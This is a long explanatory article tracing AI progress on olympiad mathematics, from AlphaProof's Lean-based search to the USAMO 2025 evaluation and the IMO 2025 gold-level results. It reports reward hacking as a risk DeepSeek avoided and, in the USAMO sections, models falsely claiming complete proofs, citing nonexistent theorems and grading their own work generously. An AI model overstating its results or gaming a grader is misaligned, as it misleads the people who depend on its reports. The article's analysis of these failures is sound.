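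Mistakes in automatic translation do little harm to training. If the translator drops the word "positive" from a problem about positive integers, the new statement may be easier to prove, harder to prove or false, but Lean can still check a proof of it. As the analyst Greg Burnham points out in *AlphaProof and the IMO* (Burnham, 2025), the team just needed many problems, whether or not each one matched its source. AlphaProof devotes half of its training attempts to disproving statements instead of proving them, which lets it use the false ones too, because a disproof that Lean accepts is as good a training example as a proof.

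The search comes from AlphaZero, the algorithm behind the company's champion programs for chess, shogi and Go. Instead of a board position, the program has an unfinished Lean proof, with the facts available so far and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic together with its arguments, and the program wins when no goals are left. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics for each position and estimates how promising the position is. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words or code) and then on 300,000 proof steps from mathlib, so that it learned from human-written Lean before it started learning from its own attempts.

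A search then runs as follows:

1. The program selects an unfinished position in its search tree. It favours positions that the network rates highly and positions it has hardly explored.
2. The network proposes several tactics, and Lean runs them. Those that cause an error drop out.
3. Each remaining tactic leads to a new position. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, for example into cases, the tree records that the proof needs all of them.
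4. The network's estimates for the new positions flow back up the tree and change which position the program selects next.

Some of AlphaProof's proofs are very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is less than 1 when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers sum to 1. AlphaProof first applies a theorem about weighted averages from mathlib, using a, b, c and d as both the numbers and their weights. This shows that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then completes the proof by calling the tactic `nlinarith` with facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a. OpenAI's model had worked in much the same way in 2022, though its hints were easier to choose.

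After each round, the network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. A scheduling program decides which statements to try next and for how long. It gives statements that it classes as interesting ten times the weight of undecided ones and a thousand times the weight of those AlphaProof has fully proved, and it drops the ones AlphaProof has disproved. Each statement starts with a budget of 250 search steps. Every failure raises the budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000 steps, which it reaches after 27 failures. AlphaProof therefore uses little computation on easy statements and searches longer when it retries harder ones.

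Experts disagreed about how much AlphaZero, the game-playing algorithm, contributed. Stanislas Polu, lead author of OpenAI's paper, wrote on Twitter that he had tried hard to get a benefit from this kind of tree search but had never convinced himself that it beat plain sampling and retraining. Users of the Lean forum discussed his remark after Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team posted the announcement *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). Jason Rute, who works on machine theorem proving, replied that AlphaZero is also a training method, and that in Meta's experiments it had learned much faster than sampling and retraining. But he too was struck by how standard the pipeline looked, with its translated problems, search and reinforcement learning. He concluded that massive computing power and a large team that gets the technical details right can achieve a lot.

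### Practising on variants of a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training while it tries to solve the problem, using versions of the problem that it generates itself. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Neither OpenAI nor Meta had described such a method for their provers.

A person who can't prove a claim about every whole number n might first try n = 1, 2 and 3, add an assumption, or prove only part of the conclusion. Some of these variants will be easy enough to prove, and the proofs may suggest an idea for the original. AlphaProof does this with millions of variants. It runs its usual training loop on them, so the network gradually specializes in one problem and closely related ones. The loop continues until the system proves the original statement or its operators stop it.

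This avoids the obstacle that Polu and colleagues had described. If the original problem is too hard, every attempt fails and the network has nothing to learn from. The variants provide a series of easier problems that lead towards the original.

The method takes a lot of computation. A TPU-day is one TPU, Google's own type of AI chip, running for a day. Hubert and colleagues give the following solve rates on Google's collection of past IMO problems in Lean.

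| Computing power per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

From the first row to the last, the computing power grows by a factor of 360,000. The increase helps in algebra and number theory, but about four in five combinatorics problems stay unsolved even at the maximum. For comparison, Polu and colleagues estimated that a full training run of their prover took 2,000 days on a single Nvidia A100 chip. AlphaProof's chips are not equivalent to A100s, but it could use a sizeable fraction of that number of chip-days on one problem.

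The table does not separate the benefit of the variants from that of more computing power, because it never compares the two methods at the same budget. Results on the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, are also less consistent. With 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 66.7% of the number theory problems and 64.3% of the analysis problems. But in geometry, its rate fell from 39.5% with 12 TPU-hours of search to 30% with 50 TPU-days of training on variants, then rose only to 35% with 500 TPU-days.

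Contamination may also have inflated the scores on old problems. Rute (2024) raised this concern about DeepSeek-Prover, a Chinese system that also learned from automatically translated problems. If the translated collection included the test problems, the prover would have attempted each of them many times before the test.

### The six problems of 2024

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Solved by | Points |
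|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | 5 | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | number theory | 25 | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | combinatorics | 45 | – | 0 |
| 4 | geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | combinatorics | 35 | – | 0 |
| 6 | algebra | 40 | AlphaProof | 7 |

AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of the problem. Its proof adds one point, E, which creates several pairs of similar triangles.

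All three problems that AlphaProof solved ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
  {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
    (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _
```

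The underscore stands for the missing answer, the set of even integers. AI systems, not people, found the answer that appears in each published theorem. According to the Nature paper, in a passage included in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python programs, suggest hundreds of candidate answers to each problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each resulting theorem.

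Many wrong candidate answers are quick to disprove. For problem 1, "all integers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has long promoted Lean, wrote in the Wieser thread that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if the team had supplied the answers.

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. The only such pair, (1, 1), is easy to guess, but the proof depends on thinking of the number ab + 1, which I call M in the argument below.

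Neither a nor b shares a factor with M. By a theorem of Euler's, there is therefore an exponent k such that aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 on division by M. The proof looks at two kinds of n:

- If n is one less than a multiple of k, then a·aⁿ leaves remainder 1. So a(aⁿ + b) leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is M itself, and M must divide aⁿ + b. By the same reasoning it divides bⁿ + a. It therefore divides their greatest common divisor, and since this eventually stops changing, it does so for every large n.
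- If n is a large multiple of k, then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is only possible if a = 1. In the same way, b = 1.

AlphaProof needed a few days to find essentially this argument, although it proved the second part first. Its Lean code is bizarre. Floris van Doorn noticed in the Wieser thread that it opens with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. It then solves the whole problem in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. The proof is still valid, since Lean checks only correctness. Burnham thinks the problem takes only one real idea. When he told o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, to work with ab + 1, it completed a valid proof in prose.

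The system did not solve the combinatorics problems. In problem 5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. If Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top and starts a new attempt. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is 3.

Students need almost no background knowledge to understand the problem, but Burnham reports that the Google DeepMind team took more than a day to state it in Lean. The word "strategy" is the difficult part, because a formal version has to define what Turbo knows after each attempt and then treat a strategy as a function that turns this knowledge into the next path. Burnham wondered whether Gemini's list of candidate answers had missed the correct one. The passage in the Wieser discussion rules this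 out, since the list included the correct answer to all four problems that needed one. AlphaProof therefore had the right theorem to prove, but it made no progress on it.

Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers. Each later term is the number of times the term before it has appeared so far, and the task is to show that the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. Human solvers typically invent a diagram to keep track of the sequence and prove half a dozen intermediate results. According to Burnham, Hubert said in a talk that AlphaProof had seemed close to one of these results, which might have earned the one additional point needed for gold. The team let it run for another day, without success.

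### Problem 6

Google DeepMind describes problem 6 as the hardest of the contest, because only five of the 609 contestants solved it. By Chen's ratings problem 3 was slightly harder, and eight contestants solved that one. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the definition on which problem 6 depends. A function f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers is "aquaesulian" (after Aquae Sulis, the Roman name of Bath, where the contest took place) if for every x and y

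```
f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y    or    f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)
```

The task is to show that there is a whole number c such that, for any aquaesulian function f, the expression f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values, and to find the smallest such c. The answer is 2.

The word "or" causes most of the trouble, since a different equation may hold for each pair x and y. Students usually start by proving general properties of f:

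1. Setting x = y = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), whichever equation holds.
2. Setting x = y = a gives f(a + f(a)) = a + f(a). With a little more work, this shows that f never takes the same value twice. Together with the first step, it follows that f(0) = 0.
3. Setting y = −f(x) then gives f(−f(x)) = −x. So f has an inverse, and f(r) + f(−r) is the difference between f(r) and the inverse of f at r.

The solver must still show that this difference has at most one value other than zero, which is harder and follows no standard pattern. The solver also needs an example where f(r) + f(−r) takes two values, since otherwise c might be 1. One such function is ⌊x⌋ − (x − ⌊x⌋), the whole part of x minus its fractional part. For this function, the sum is 0 if r is a whole number and −2 if it isn't.

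AlphaProof reached the upper bound differently. Its proof applies the condition to one pair of values after another, and each application splits the argument into two cases. After ten applications there could be as many as 1,024 cases, although many end immediately in a contradiction. Burnham found no general properties of f in the proof and calls it "about as low of a 'low road' as a solution could possibly take". Epoch AI, for which Burnham wrote a preview of the 2025 contest, says that the official marking guide contains seven solutions to this problem, none of which resembles AlphaProof's.

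Timothy Gowers, who marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, was much more enthusiastic. In the company's announcement, he called the program's ability to find "a non-obvious construction like this" very impressive and well beyond what he had thought possible. The announcement does not identify the construction. If he meant the example function in problem 6, he and Burnham do not really disagree, since Burnham also says that finding an example is not trivial and directs his criticism at the other half of the solution.

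Burnham's interpretation of the headline result is the better one. A long case analysis is exactly what a tree search with a perfect checker should be good at, and AlphaProof's training rewarded any proof that Lean accepted, however inelegant. But his conclusion that such systems were not yet doing interesting mathematics rests on two proofs and two failures, which he acknowledges is a small sample.

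Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, argued in the Wieser thread that mathematicians often want to know whether a small claim is true before they build on it, and that a bare "yes" would help even if nobody could follow the proof. Buzzard was more doubtful about research, where problems draw on much more theory than the olympiad's short list of techniques.

### Three days and a hand translation

One weakness of the comparison with silver medallists is time. Students had nine hours for the whole paper, while Google DeepMind's system took from minutes for one problem to three days, by the company's account. Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems with three days for each. Epoch AI considers the time difference unimportant, since engineers can usually speed up a system that works. That is a fair answer if the question is what machines can do at all, but it is less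 convincing as a defence of the medal comparison. Problem 6, which supplied a quarter of the system's points, is hard for students partly because its many steps take so long.

People translated the problems into formal language because the automatic translator was reliable enough for training material but not for contest problems. Translating problem 5 took substantial work.

Neither weakness affects the correctness of the proofs. The system missed gold partly through bad luck. Its four complete solutions left it below the 2024 gold cutoff, which 58 contestants reached, but Epoch AI notes that four would have been enough for gold in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest. The 2024 exam also suited AlphaProof poorly, as only three of those ten years had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as those of 2024.

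AlphaProof was a large advance over the Lean provers of 2022, however its score is interpreted. Those provers had solved mostly easier problems from past exams. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems on an exam that could not have been in its training data, including one that only five contestants solved.

Google DeepMind was already trying a Gemini-based system on the same six problems. It read them in English and reasoned in ordinary language, so it needed neither Lean nor a translator. Evan Chen and others helped evaluate its work. The company wrote that the results "showed great promise" but did not publish a score.

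## September 2024 to June 2025: strong on answers, weak on proofs

AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean could check, but general-purpose language models improved at mathematics in a different way. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. Within six months, such models matched the best US school students on contests that require only a numerical answer. But when researchers asked them for proofs in March 2025, most earned less than 5% of the points.

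### Training on final answers

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about R1, a model of similar strength that it released in January 2025. R1 learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of training works like this:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes a group of separate attempts. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
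2. A program finds the final answer in each attempt, which the model usually has to put in a box, and compares it with the stored answer. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group average. This number is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps training stable.

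For an attempt i with reward rᵢ, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage as

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

If the model makes eight attempts and two reach the right answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. OpenAI's Lean prover of 2022 had the same difficulty with theorems far beyond its ability.

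DeepSeek first applied this method to a base model that had seen no worked examples of long reasoning, producing R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero learned to reason, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected examples. The rewards may not account for all of R1's skill, since Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that the base model's training text may have included the output of other companies' models.

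According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A false step in an attempt that reaches the correct answer therefore gets as much reinforcement as the sound steps.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the IMO's format and comparable difficulty, shows how easily this can happen. It asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

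```
[ C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ ] / (n + 1)
```

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. For n = 2 the sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even, so odd values of k are out. Trying n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 1, 2, 5 and 14 for k = 2, and 1, 6, 41 and 362 for k = 4. A solver might now guess that every even k works. The guess is right, and an answer checker would give it the full reward. But the proof for even k is nearly all of the problem, and this solver hasn't started it.

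DeepSeek decided against using a second model to judge the reasoning as well because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a grader's mistakes instead of solving the problem. Greg Burnham, who quotes DeepSeek's explanation in Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, thought the danger would be at least as great for proofs, since a grader that rewards confident jargon would train the model to use it in place of sound reasoning.

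### Scores on the AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the qualifying contest for the USAMO, can be graded by checking final answers alone, since each is a whole number from 0 to 999. Contestants have three hours for 15 questions. There are two versions of the exam each year, so AI developers usually report scores as a percentage of 30 questions. GPT-4o's score below comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the others come from *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025).

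| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 9.3% | – |
| o1 (OpenAI) | preview September 2024, full version December 2024 | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 78.7% | 70.4% |
| o3-mini, high setting (OpenAI) | January 2025 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 92% | 86.7% |

Differences of a few points mean little, since one question is worth 3.3 points and results vary between runs. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* quotes OpenAI's own figure of 79.2% for o1 on the 2024 papers.

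Contamination inflated the scores in the 2024 column. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the two years' contests with those of human contestants, to correct for differences in difficulty. Most models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 questions than the human results would predict, and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ did almost 60 points better. Eight of the 30 questions in the 2025 papers also closely resembled problems already online, though these were mostly easy ones.

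The improvement was still real. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 scored below 10% on the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is harder than the AIME and showed much less contamination. Scores rose sharply with o1 and kept rising. On the 2025 AIME, o3-mini, which came out just before the contest, scored almost as high as the top 1% of human contestants, who averaged 84.4%.

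These numbers are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the same research group, reports that by 2026 such contests had almost stopped being a useful test of the leading models.

### The USAMO test

The USAMO of 19 and 20 March 2025 provided six new problems that required proofs. Within hours of the problems' release, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave them to six reasoning models, and they later extended the test to eleven. Each model attempted each problem four times. They told the models in the prompt that human judges would grade the answer, that it had to include every step, and that stating the result was not enough.

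Four judges marked the solutions without seeing the models' preliminary reasoning. All had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently graded each problem out of 7 points. The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the team wrote its own from solutions it had found online and checked.

Problem 1 gives an idea of what the judges wanted. For fixed positive whole numbers k and d, the task is to prove that for every large enough odd n, all digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. With k = 2 the pattern is easy to see. The two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, so 9² = 81 is written with the digits 4 and 9 in base 18. The general proof is short as well:

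- Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Digit i is R/(2n)ⁱ rounded down, where R is the remainder when nᵏ is divided by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹.
- There are at most k digits, because nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ. So i is less than k, and both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹. Therefore R is too.
- R can't be zero, because nᵏ is odd and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is even. So R is at least nⁱ⁺¹, and the digit is at least n/2ⁱ rounded down. This exceeds d once n is large enough.

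The marking scheme gave one point for a formula for the digits, three for the key rearrangement, two for the lower bound and one for finishing the proof. It gave no points for spotting the pattern for k = 2, and a solver who forgot to show that there are at most k digits lost the last point.

The table shows each model's average over its four attempts.

| Model | Released | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Total, of 42 |
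|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | before the contest | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | before the contest | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | before the contest | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | before the contest | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | before the contest | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | before the contest | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | before the contest | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
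| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | April | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | April | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 28 May | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |

The seven older models produced 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3 on problem 1, received full marks. Running o1-pro cost $228, more than 500 times as much as QwQ, for the same score. The four newer models did much better, but almost entirely on problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points on any of the other four problems. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) set the minimum for an honourable mention at 14 points (*2025 USAMO Awardees*, 2025), which is more than the best model's average.

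The results for the newer models are less certain. Petrov and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public, but the version they tested is dated 25 March, five days after the contest. Contamination is still unlikely, since companies need much longer than five days to add new material to a model's training. It is harder to rule out for the updated R1, which appeared ten weeks after the contest. The solutions from these four models and Grok 3 were also not fully anonymous to the judges, because the team added those models after the first round of grading.

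### How the proofs failed

For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first serious error. Faulty logic was the most common. On problem 2, for example, Claude proved a claim for a single case and then used it for all cases. Other solutions relied on false assumptions. On problem 4, a geometry problem, o3-mini assumed a point was outside a circle when it was inside. The same model often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it.

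Many attempts contained no workable idea. Problem 3 is to determine whether Alice or Bob can force a win in a game. Most models argued for Bob, but the answer is Alice. Models also tended to repeat the same failed approach in all four attempts. Algebra and arithmetic were generally reliable, except in the original R1. Nine of the 44 attempts at problem 4 were correct, and all nine used long calculations and none of the geometric observations a student would look for.

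Some of the failures seem to result directly from training on final answers. Models boxed answers to problems that only asked for a proof. On problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even values of k satisfy the condition, but then settled on a single number and boxed "2". Models also checked small cases and declared that the pattern always holds. In a different kind of failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck and cited theorems that the judges could not find anywhere. It did this in all four of its attempts at problem 6.

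Students usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always wrote that they had solved it. Petrov and colleagues noted only two exceptions, both attempts at problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Prompting may partly explain this. In Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, Burnham gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the six USAMO problems and the six from the 2024 IMO, and told it to end with a fixed sentence if it had not found a complete proof. By his own marking, nine of its twelve solutions were wrong, and three of those ended with the sentence. He then showed it the other solutions in a fresh session and asked whether they had significant gaps. It flagged four of the six wrong ones and none of the three correct ones. In the same test, o3-mini gave six wrong solutions without the sentence and flagged only one of them in the second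 round.

Models graded each other's proofs poorly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading. Human judges had given o3-mini an average of 0.9 points, but o3-mini gave its own work 19.5. Claude's marks were similarly generous. The best of the three graders, o4-mini, came close to the human marks for some models, but overrated the four OpenAI models by 8.5 points on average and the other seven by 2.8. It scored o1-pro slightly above the updated R1, although the human judges had given o1-pro 1.2 points and R1 12.6.

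These errors matter for training as well as testing. If a company had used o3-mini to decide which proofs to reward in early 2025, most of the rewarded proofs would have been bad.

### A missing ability or an untrained one?

Petrov and colleagues concluded that the models were far from capable of rigorous olympiad reasoning and that closing the gap would take "substantial advances". They suggested that methods like GRPO might not be enough for work that requires logical precision. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the first results dismal in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. In *Proof or Bluff*, on the Lean forum, van Doorn (2025) took the results as support for his view that complicated mathematics needs a trusted checker such as Lean, but he wasn't sure how strong the argument was because new techniques might make the models significantly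 better.

Burnham's simpler explanation was that, as far as anyone outside the companies knew, nobody had trained these models directly to write correct proofs, so it was not surprising that they were bad at it. His main example was problem 2, which Evan Chen's difficulty scale puts at 30, or medium-hard. It concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

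Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a solution with a marking scheme. It assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction:

1. Pick any k + 1 of the roots and ignore the rest. The polynomial with just these roots still satisfies every condition, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1. (1 point)
2. Leaving out one root at a time gives n divisors of degree n − 1. Each has a zero coefficient, which can't be the first or the last. That leaves n − 2 positions for n divisors, so two of them have a zero in the same position. (2 points)
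3. Now leave out both of the roots that distinguish these two divisors. A short calculation shows that the remaining polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row. (2 points)
4. A polynomial whose roots are all real and different can't have two zero coefficients in a row. If it did, differentiating it enough times would produce a repeated root at zero, but the derivatives of such a polynomial never have repeated roots. (2 points)

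The first step is routine, but Burnham could not get any model to take it. He sampled Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini dozens of times. He also asked them to list as many observations about the problem as possible, and the step never appeared. Yet when he asked o4-mini whether the step was valid, it correctly explained why it was. This is roughly what one would expect if the model's training had never rewarded such steps. Burnham admitted that he might have underestimated how hard the step is to find.

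On 20 May 2025, at its annual developer conference, Google presented Deep Think, an experimental mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that it had solved this problem. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the mode only briefly. The model develops several hypotheses in parallel and criticises them before settling on an answer. Google's accompanying announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, called the USAMO score "impressive" without stating it in the text. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) gives the score as 49.4%. That is 20.7 points out of 42, just under what three solved problems would earn.

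Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in August, saw this as models realising a potential already visible in March, when he wrote that o3-mini seemed to have much of the raw material for problem 2 and that minor improvements would probably be enough. The speed of the change supports his view. Average scores on problem 1 rose from 2 points or less to 6.5 within a week of the contest, and language models did this without Lean or any other outside checker.

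The evidence has weaknesses, however. The problems had been public for two months when Google announced the Deep Think result, and the scores depend heavily on who does the testing. Google DeepMind's *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later gave o3 52.4% on the same six problems, compared with 22% from Petrov and colleagues. The version of Deep Think that Google released in August also got 52.4%, and the special version that reached a gold-medal score at the IMO in July got 69.0%.

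Grading was also less of an obstacle than it had seemed in March. Ma and colleagues tested newer models as graders on solutions that experts had already marked. Without guidance, o3 overrated solutions by an average of 0.9 points out of 7. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, its marks were right on average, though individual marks were still off by about one point. A grader of that quality could plausibly provide rewards for training on proofs, which the models of early 2025 had lacked.

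"Untrained" is therefore the better description for the easy and medium problems. The spring results are much weaker evidence about the hard ones. If Deep Think solved the other three problems, its score of 49.4% means it earned almost no points on problems 3, 5 and 6, and no publicly tested model had earned more than scattered points on them.

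## July 2025: gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language

On the March 2025 USAMO, every model that Petrov and colleagues tested earned less than a third of the points. Four months later, an unnamed experimental language model from OpenAI and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each wrote complete proofs for five of the six IMO problems. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. Both companies say that their model read the official problems, answered in prose and kept to the students' limit of four and a half hours per session. Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with rectangular tiles.

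Press reports differ on the human results. Radio Kraków's *Sukces krakowskich licealistów w Australii to najlepszy wynik od ponad 50 lat*, for example, gives 67 gold medals and 103 silver. The IMO lists 72 gold, 104 silver and 145 bronze medals among 630 contestants from 110 countries. Five contestants, two of them from China, had perfect scores. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for China ranks the team's next member sixth, with 40 points. On the IMO's page for Singapore, 35 points ranks 27th and 34 points ranks 73rd, so 26 students beat the two models and 46 tied with them, one more than in Marcus's count.

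Problem 6 accounts for most of the difference among the top scores. The programmer Simon Willison reports that only six contestants received all seven points for it and 55 others received at least one (2025, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

### What Google disclosed

In Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) stress that the new system, unlike the one from 2024, needed neither hand translation nor days of computation.

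The model used parallel thinking, as Deep Think had in May, and could combine several possible solutions before answering. For the olympiad version, Google added reinforcement learning on data that included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Burnham had suspected that the spring models lacked this kind of training.

Google also gave the model access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and included general hints on how to approach IMO problems in its instructions. Students also prepare with past solutions and a coach's advice, but they cannot take the solutions into the exam. Google did not say in the announcement whether the model could consult the collection while it worked. The collection could not have contained the new problems, so at most it supplied techniques.

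A good deal of human work also went into the system. Luong and Lockhart thank 50 experts, including professional mathematicians, for providing data and evaluations.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Alexander Wei, who led the work, announced OpenAI's result in a series of posts on X. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces much of the series. Wei emphasised that the model had no tools or internet access, and that the company had reached this level through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute (computing power used while solving a problem) rather than methods specific to the olympiad.

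Wei and two colleagues, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, gave a fuller account in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The three were the core team, though they relied on OpenAI's existing models and infrastructure. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the final push for the contest took around two months.

The central claim is that OpenAI found a way to apply reinforcement learning beyond questions with a final answer, to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as proofs. Wei said that early improvement on these tasks persuaded the team to continue when some colleagues were sceptical.

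The model also worked for much longer than its predecessors. Brown said it thinks for hours, while o1 thought for seconds. The team ran many processes in parallel, using a "multi-agent" method that Brown declined to describe in detail. He pointed out that long thinking slows down testing. If a model needs a month for a problem, its developers have to wait a month to find out whether a change has helped.

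Outsiders cannot easily judge how general the approach was. Brown and Wei had both worked on Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, and Brown said such projects took years and produced systems that could do only one thing. This time they wanted techniques that OpenAI could use in its other products. But Brown also wrote that the company had trained on high-quality mathematical data it had collected and curated, and another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, described the olympiad-specific work as "very little", which implies there was some. "General-purpose" therefore fits the techniques better than the training data.

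As Wei's comparison with poetry implies, mathematical proofs are also easier to judge than most hard-to-verify work, so success with them is weaker evidence about tasks where competent judges disagree.

### "No answer" on problem 6

OpenAI's team used a lot of computing power on problem 6, and the model eventually returned "no answer". Hsu said this was disappointing after so much work, but better than an invented solution. While the model was running, the team could read its working, which repeatedly included remarks such as "seems hard".

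The models that took the USAMO in March had almost always claimed to have a proof, whether or not they did. A model that can tell when it doesn't have one is far more useful to a mathematician, who otherwise has to search every fluent argument for the flaw. In Brown's second example, a mathematics professor at Stanford had been sending him the same problem after each new reasoning model came out, and each model had returned a wrong solution. The new one could not solve it either, but it recognised that it had failed.

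The developers picked these two cases, and OpenAI has not published what the model wrote about problem 6. Brown claimed only that the model admits failure "at least more frequently".

Google has revealed less about its attempt. Luong and Lockhart write that the IMO confirmed Google's submitted answers as complete and correct, which suggests that Google submitted no answer to problem 6. They do not say whether the model or its operators made that decision.

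Wei expected hard combinatorics to remain a weakness. He said such problems often need one large leap, while the models are better at problems they can solve in many smaller steps. He added that in OpenAI's tests the model did better on problems from the Putnam, the contest for undergraduates, than on IMO problems, because the Putnam allows less time per problem and depends more on knowledge.

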